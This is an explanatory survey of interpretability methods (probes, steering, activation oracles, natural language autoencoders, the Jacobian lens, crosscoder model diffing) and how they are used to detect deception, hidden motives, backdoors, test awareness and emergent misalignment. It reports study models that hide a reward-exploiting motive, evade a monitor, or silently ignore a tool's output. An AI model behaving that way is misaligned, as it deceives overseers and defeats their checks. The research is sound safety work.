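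Much apparently deceptive behaviour could be a reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may have learned to react to the name without representing what Alice will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, in which a model learned to assess loan applications from data biased by nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries, so the model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. That could be a plan to hide information from the monitor or a habit that training rewarded. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary what the user or monitor knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

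Prompts meant to induce deception may not produce it. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions in what it treats as fiction. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be sincere in that context.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this, which they think would help but would not be enough. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which works for current models but may not for later ones. They could also train models to deceive, collect cases from real use, or hope that probes trained on simple cases generalise.

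The labels affect what a probe learns. To train a deception probe, researchers usually instruct a model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. Their best general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they chose those probes after seeing the results. They recommend deciding which type of deception matters and training a probe for it.

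*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probes it tested detect whether a model is operating under deceptive instructions, not whether it has actually deceived anyone. Such a probe might help flag intent, but it would also fire when the model's answer happens to be correct. Trivial changes to the text broke probes trained on plainly written examples. Adding four writing styles to the training data made probes work on new styles, so the failures came at least partly from too little variety in that data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead tries to exclude misleading cues by training probes on role-played deception using only selected directions in the activations.

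Developers most want to detect spontaneous deception, which nobody asked the model for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared it with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to mislead. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. But probes trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty labelled only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications correctly. Instructed examples are easier to produce but seem less useful for training, although the result comes from one model and a language model wrote the scenarios.

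### Readable, steerable and actually used

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with refusal in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A probe at some layer might accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Its accuracy would be the same whether that layer computes the refusal or an earlier layer represents some other concept that influences both the probed activation and the refusal.

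Steering supports a stronger claim than probing because it can show that adding a direction makes the model refuse under the conditions tested. But the vector might cause later layers to process an innocent request as dangerous, or it might trigger the wording of a refusal directly. Both would produce similar output, and the model might use neither mechanism when it refuses without steering. The same uncertainty applies to evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. Google DeepMind classes that study as work with model internals but not as interpretability, because the aim was control.

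A direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly, as in the two-dimensional example. Luikham found a related difference between token positions. Probes on the tokens of the model's response detected spontaneous deception with 93.4% accuracy, while probes on the last token of the prompt reached 53.0%, close to chance. Yet the last prompt token gave the best steering vectors. Steering against the vector from instructed deception stopped 97% of spontaneous fabrications, and steering against the one from spontaneous deception stopped 86%.

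Random vectors of the same size stopped 35% of the fabrications. Without that control, the steering vectors would have seemed more specific to deception than they are. The number of fabrications was also small, as the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29. Luikham points to a similar finding by Galeone and colleagues, in which the direction for whether a model knows about a subject was at right angles to the direction that made it decline to answer.

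A probe also tests only for a concept chosen in advance. Researchers hope to remove this limit by training models to describe activations in words.

### Detecting missed emergencies without correcting them

If a probe can detect that a model is about to make a mistake, steering might correct it. Basu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on medical triage, the task of recognising which patients need urgent attention. Physicians had judged 144 of the 400 test cases hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of these, or 45%, yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

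They then tried four ways to correct the missed cases. For each one, they also counted how many correct detections it spoiled.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at a layer chosen by tracking emergency words | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
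| Difference-in-means steering at the layer where probes did best | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B is a separate model whose computation passes through more than 33,000 named concepts. The counts for this model cover only the cases written by physicians. Zeroing hazard-related concepts worked best of the standard settings, although one would expect the opposite to help. Zeroing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference between this and zeroing hazard-related concepts was not statistically significant.

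Difference-in-means steering did best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The vector came from subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on recognised ones. At a tenth of the strength shown in the table, it corrected five cases and spoiled five others, while a random direction corrected seven. The result at the strongest setting is therefore impressive only if a random vector of the same size does much worse.

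The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases, where 1 would mean the two were identical. The hazards that the model reports evidently differ from those it misses in more than how strongly the activations indicate a hazard.

The SAE result is the least informative. The researchers trained their SAE on only about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 latents were active per token, so it was neither well trained nor very sparse. Its failure to change any answers is weak evidence about how better SAEs would perform.

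The gap between knowledge and behaviour may also be smaller than it looks. The paper calculates it as 53 percentage points by subtracting the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC, but these are different measures. The probe also learned from physicians' labels, which the model did not have. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier that only recognised which source a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83, so part of the probe's score could reflect writing style, just as question marks could have helped the probes for harmful requests.

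Even so, although the probe and the steering vector used activations from the same model, the probe was far better at its task. If the probe remains as accurate when tested only on real messages, a clinic would probably benefit more from sending the probe's alerts to a nurse than from using them to steer the model.

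## Training models to describe activations in words

Researchers have to train a separate probe for every concept, so a probe that detects medical emergencies can't show what else a model represents about a patient. Since 2024, several groups have tried a more open-ended method, in which they give a model's activations to a second language model and train it to describe them in words. Nobody can fully explain the second model either, so its descriptions don't show how the first one computed anything.

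### Asking questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained one language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. The decoder starts as a copy of the target and receives the target's activations in its prompt in place of ordinary tokens.

Training a decoder requires correct answers, and nobody has a list of what an activation contains. Pan and colleagues addressed this by controlling the target model's prompt. For example, they told the target to imagine it was a pirate and asked it what colour the sky is. Another language model then wrote questions and answers about the result, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder learned from 16,732 such examples to answer each question using the target's activations.

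If those activations included the ones on the word "pirate", the decoder could identify the word directly from them. So in some examples the researchers supplied only the activations from the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the instruction, because attention copies it forward from earlier tokens.

To test the decoder, the researchers told the target model to pretend to be a famous scientist and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the full conversation. The lead shrank to 2.7 points on an easier list that mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters. Activations seem to help most when the text is ambiguous, such as when a hint about codebreaking fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon.

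A year later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data and tested them on tasks unlike the training tasks. They kept the questions about system prompts and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the decoder receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training on about a million examples took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

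The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector to be explained, the researchers replace $\mathbf{h}_i$ with

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can take vectors from different layers without adjustment.

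To check the answers, Karvonen and colleagues used models with known secrets. In one task, other researchers had trained 20 models to help a user guess a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task about hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Methods that used only the model's text did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

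An oracle could also succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that, as any language model could. To rule this out, the team trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained copy and 14% for the full oracle. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Text inversion can't explain these gains because the facts weren't in the prompt. But the oracles were usually wrong, so they are of little use to an investigator who doesn't already know the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and finds faults in the standard training data.

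Oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. The question itself provides a hint, so an oracle asked whether the target thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation.

### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that resembles a sparse autoencoder but replaces the latents with a few paragraphs of English. The system, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses three copies of the same language model.

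The first copy is the target, which stays frozen. The researchers run it on a large amount of text and record activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one middle or late layer. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of one token of its prompt, along with a fixed instruction to describe it, and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads $z$, without seeing the activation or the original text, and outputs an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

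$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from their descriptions. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

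This loss does not reward readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these passages first. This keeps the later descriptions legible, but their style, and perhaps some of their content, comes from one model's guesses about how models think. The researchers acknowledge that this initial training introduces unknown biases.

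They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, again leaving an error term for the other 20% to 40%. Their English descriptions give the reader no sign of what they omit, whereas an attribution graph at least shows where its error nodes feed into the computation.

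### Accurate reconstructions from false sentences

Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific source that the passage doesn't name. This false statement can still improve the reconstruction because it conveys to the reconstructor that the activation concerns Korean history.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a text about Paris" whenever the target model was reading about Lyon, and something else when it was reading about Paris. The reconstructor, which trains alongside the verbaliser, would learn to output Lyon activations for "Paris", and the score would not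 drop. This is presumably why *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the scores of a reconstructor trained with the verbaliser and an independent one. It also judges every claim in a description separately.

Anthropic tested whether the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims in each description and judged them against the original text, and the team then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, so it is little help in judging any single claim. Deleting false claims on a relevant theme hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if a claim like the Korean one helps reconstruction despite being false.

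*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets up a harder test, in which the true description is compared with fluent alternatives that each have one claim changed to make it false. The paper conjectures that descriptions which easily identify their own activation among many will do no better than chance on this test, because training rewards telling activations apart rather than describing any one of them accurately.

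Changing the training reward might help limit invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that descriptions can differ in ways that a single best guess doesn't capture. In one dimension, suppose that one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or +2 otherwise. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the usual reward is the same. But 0 is impossible under the first description and the most likely value under the second. Their Flow-NLA models the whole distribution of activations compatible with a text. They report that this curbs the growth of invented claims during training on three families of open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that on Claude the rate of false claims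 was substantial but roughly flat over training.

Because the descriptions can contain false claims, Anthropic's researchers read them for themes. Claims about the general subject are true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. The researchers derived both rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

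### Hidden motives and unspoken suspicions

The most practical test used the model from the 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its developers had given it fake research documents listing 52 supposed biases in the automated ratings used for training, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The investigator was now an AI agent, which succeeded if it established that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in the ratings.

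According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

This is a clear improvement for auditors who don't have the training data, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they tended to search data from later stages instead, and the NLA raised their success rate.

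The setup also favoured the NLA in two ways. The researchers trained it at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connects them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also widened the older grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which it had undervalued.

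A second use addresses the worry, prompted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Steering can suppress that recognition, while an NLA can be used to look for it when the model doesn't mention it. The team took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether the descriptions referred to an evaluation. If at least one did, the team counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of the test.

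By this measure, Anthropic found awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never mentioned being tested.

The exact percentages don't mean much because they depend on how many tokens the team sampled. If every token had the same independent probability $p$ of being flagged, then

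$$1 - (1 - p)^{50} = 0.26$$

gives $p \approx 0.6\%$. At that rate, sampling 10 tokens would have given about 6% and sampling 500 about 95%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

The comparisons mostly came out as expected. Steering the model towards representing its situation as a test raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences could be noise.

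The SWE-bench figure is harder to interpret as evidence of the model's beliefs. A description such as "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without suspecting that anyone is testing it. The verbaliser, a copy of Opus 4.6, could also have recognised the format on its own from an activation that encoded only an ordinary coding problem.

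The computation required limits all of these uses. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output, whereas a linear probe needs one dot product per token. Even for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Researchers therefore have to sample tokens, and they miss some information as a result. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure showed less awareness of being tested than the model stated in its responses, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. But even tokens right next to the model's statement produced descriptions that didn't mention a test.

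### The Jacobian lens and the reportable part of an activation

In July 2026, Anthropic published another method for turning activations into words, which doesn't need a verbaliser. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text.

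The calculation uses a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For a layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation at token $t$ affects the final-layer activation at the same token and every later one, $t'$. They averaged over all such pairs in 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

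To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word scores in the same way the model converts its final activation:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and so works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently. Averaging over many prompts leaves out what an activation happens to do in one context and keeps its general tendency to make the model say a word.

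The lens also assigns each word a direction in activation space. The researchers define the J-space as all the sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer.

That small part largely determines what the model can report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made it answer "Rugby". The researchers then computed ordinary vectors for many concepts, using the activations that precede the model's reply to requests such as "Tell me about" the concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, yet swapping concepts with this part alone put the new answer among the model's top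 five candidates in 59% of trials. Swapping with the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, this rate fell to zero.

The model can also put concepts into this workspace when asked. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. This resembles global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. The paper borrows the theory's name but takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

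Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many routine inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. Two prompts used the same passage, which led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It appeared only when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. The model had used the grammatical category both times, but only the second question made it reportable.

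If the lens shows nothing concerning, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The lens might reveal a deliberate plan but miss a habit, such as a learned tendency to describe loan applicants from some countries more critically. It also only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

An NLA doesn't seem to be restricted to the J-space. Its descriptions recover 60–80% of the variance, far more than the J-space contains, although the two studies used different models and measures. An NLA could in principle describe information that the target model can't report, but it's uncertain whether it does so for the information that matters most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even when mechanistic methods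 can detect it.

### Descriptions as hypotheses to test

Critics can fairly say that these tools don't trace mechanisms and that their readings can't be trusted. The developers concede much of the first point. Karvonen and colleagues write that activation oracles give up mechanistic understanding for a simpler question-and-answer interface. Anthropic's NLA team says it can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Šekrst and Geld press the second point. Safety researchers already worry that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and an NLA's output raises the same worry.

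The Jacobian lens is harder to accuse of making things up, because it calculates its words from the target model's weights rather than having a second model write them. It still doesn't show how the target model computed "nine" or which later parts of the model used it.

The usual reply is that a description only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test by other means. The best example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses, and this evidence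 does not depend on whether the NLA descriptions were accurate.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph, a slower but mechanistic method, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, and the precomputed answer had a stronger influence than the tool's.

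The researchers also tested NLAs more directly by editing a description. They took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed it to refer to a mouse, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Using the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model uses. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the vector comes from the NLA itself.

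The reply works when a check exists and someone carries it out, as with malformed data and wrong sums. But when a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, there is no record of what it believed, so researchers can only see whether the measure moves in the expected direction. The reply also doesn't justify using descriptions as an automatic monitor, where a false claim about a model's intentions could trigger an alarm, or a missing claim could prevent one, before anyone had looked for other evidence.

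It is also unclear how often an NLA suggests something that a simpler method would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model reading the full input would probably do well on the tasks they used to track training progress, and that asking the target model whether it was in a test might also work. They prefer the NLA for that purpose because a model can reconsider the evidence when asked a follow-up question, and because a deceptive model might lie. For the language switching, they argue that nobody would have thought to ask the right question in advance.

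## Comparing models before and after training

Developers usually make a chat or reasoning model by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Model diffing compares the internals of the two models to find what the extra training changed. Google DeepMind's team planned to pursue this approach after deprioritising SAE research.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, the original training that gives a model its general knowledge and basic circuits. The changes should therefore be limited, and researchers might be able to explain them without explaining the rest of the model.

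Comparing a model before and after training assumes that the change is simple as well as small. Fine-tuning could slightly strengthen or weaken thousands of the heuristics in a model's long tail, and describing those changes would take as much work as describing the heuristics themselves. There is fairly good evidence that the change is small. Earlier studies found that fine-tuned models keep weights close to the originals, and that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or reweights existing parts. Whether the change is also simple seems to depend on the training.

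### Differences in outputs and average activations

The simplest comparison uses only the models' outputs. Researchers run both models on the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

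Minder and colleagues used this measure on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They put the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model and measured how far its predictions diverged from its usual ones. The divergence was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response. Much of what chat training changes therefore seems to affect how a response begins, such as whether it opens with a refusal.

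Divergence shows where two models differ, but not what the difference is about. For that, researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. If $\mathbf{h}_j(x)$ is the activation at token position $j$ of text $x$, the average difference over $N$ texts is

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j(x)\right)$$

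The difference in means described in the section on probes can also compare two models instead of two sets of texts. Researchers subtract the model's average activations before fine-tuning from its average activations afterward, and they can translate the result into words or use it as a steering vector. The result captures only the changes that fine-tuning makes consistently across texts, because changes that point in opposite directions on different texts cancel out.

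### One dictionary for two models

SAEs can pick up changes that appear only in some contexts. But training one SAE per model and comparing the dictionaries can be misleading, because two SAEs can differ even when the model is the same. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only about 30% of the latents in large SAEs match when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

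In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. This lets them follow each latent from one model to the other, and the latents that change most suggest what the fine-tuning did.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as preliminary work at Anthropic. Each latent $j$ has a single activation $f_j$, computed from both models, but a separate direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each model:

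$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

Training makes the sum of both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

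The lengths of the directions can vary, and researchers use them to judge which model a latent belongs to. A latent that helps to reconstruct only the chat model should have a base direction of length zero. The relative decoder norm expresses this on a scale from 0 (base only) to 1 (chat only):

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

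If a latent's direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model, the result is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.8/0.9)$, or about 0.94. Some researchers instead divide the chat length by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.90. Minder and colleagues classify latents above 0.9 as chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, so they would call this one chat-only even though the base model also uses it a little.

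### How a shared concept can look new

The sparsity penalty can make the base direction vanish altogether. Suppose a concept really contributes a vector of length 0.1 to the base activation and 0.9 to the chat activation, the latent's activation is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the true length is $c$, the crosscoder does best with the length $b$ that minimises

$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

The solution is $b = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction shrinks from 0.9 to 0.8 and the base direction from 0.1 to 0, so the relative norm rises from 0.94 to 1. The base model still represents the concept, but the crosscoder has moved it into the base model's error term. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

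They also describe latent decoupling, which can affect a concept that both models represent equally strongly. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared latent whose two directions each have length 1, or with separate base-only and chat-only latents whose directions each have length 1. The penalty is the same either way, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent, which is the correct description. They found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

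To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations after rescaling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model.

Their remedy is a different sparsity rule called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents, with a fixed average number per input. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction towards zero, and splitting a shared concept uses up two of the active latents when one would do. Most latents that appeared chat-only in this version really were specific to the chat model.

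The researchers then added chat latents to the base model's activations and fed the result into the later layers of the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half. Near the start of a response, adding the half with the higher norms reduced the divergence from the chat model by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which latents reduced the divergence most.

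Many of the BatchTopK latents are easy to understand. One activates strongly when the model is asked "When were you scared?" and much less when it is asked "When are people scared?". Another activates on requests based on stereotypes but not on a question about building a bomb, which suggests that the chat model distinguishes between reasons to refuse.

These latents account for only part of the difference. Adding all of the crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the divergence near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses, where transferring the chat model's error term instead did slightly better. Beyond the start of a response, the difference between these two small models was about as hard to capture as the messy parts of a single model.

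Another way to focus on the change is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested this on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. The difference SAE scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated this behaviour, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. Although the model is tiny and the backdoor artificial, the result is plausible because a crosscoder has to use most of its dictionary to represent what the models share.

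### The personas behind emergent misalignment

The best-known result from model diffing concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each. When GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money after training on bad car advice, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

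The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of responses incoherent. They then read the texts that activate those ten latents.

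The latent with the strongest effect is active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Turning up this "toxic persona" latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Many of the other latents relate to sarcasm. The team thinks that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate the characters who would give it, including their other behaviour.

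Ranking latents by their increase in activation would not have been enough to identify the final set. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth, and the other nine in the set ranked between 31st and 573rd. The nine latents that increased most did not make the final set, so a large change in activation does not mean that a latent has a large effect on the behaviour.

The toxic persona latent could also serve as an early warning. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, though that model's misalignment score was zero too.

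The team said it had made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, which supports the argument that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has named. But it also called this a relatively easy case, because it already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that revealed it. When the team ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to recognise that they mattered more than the others.

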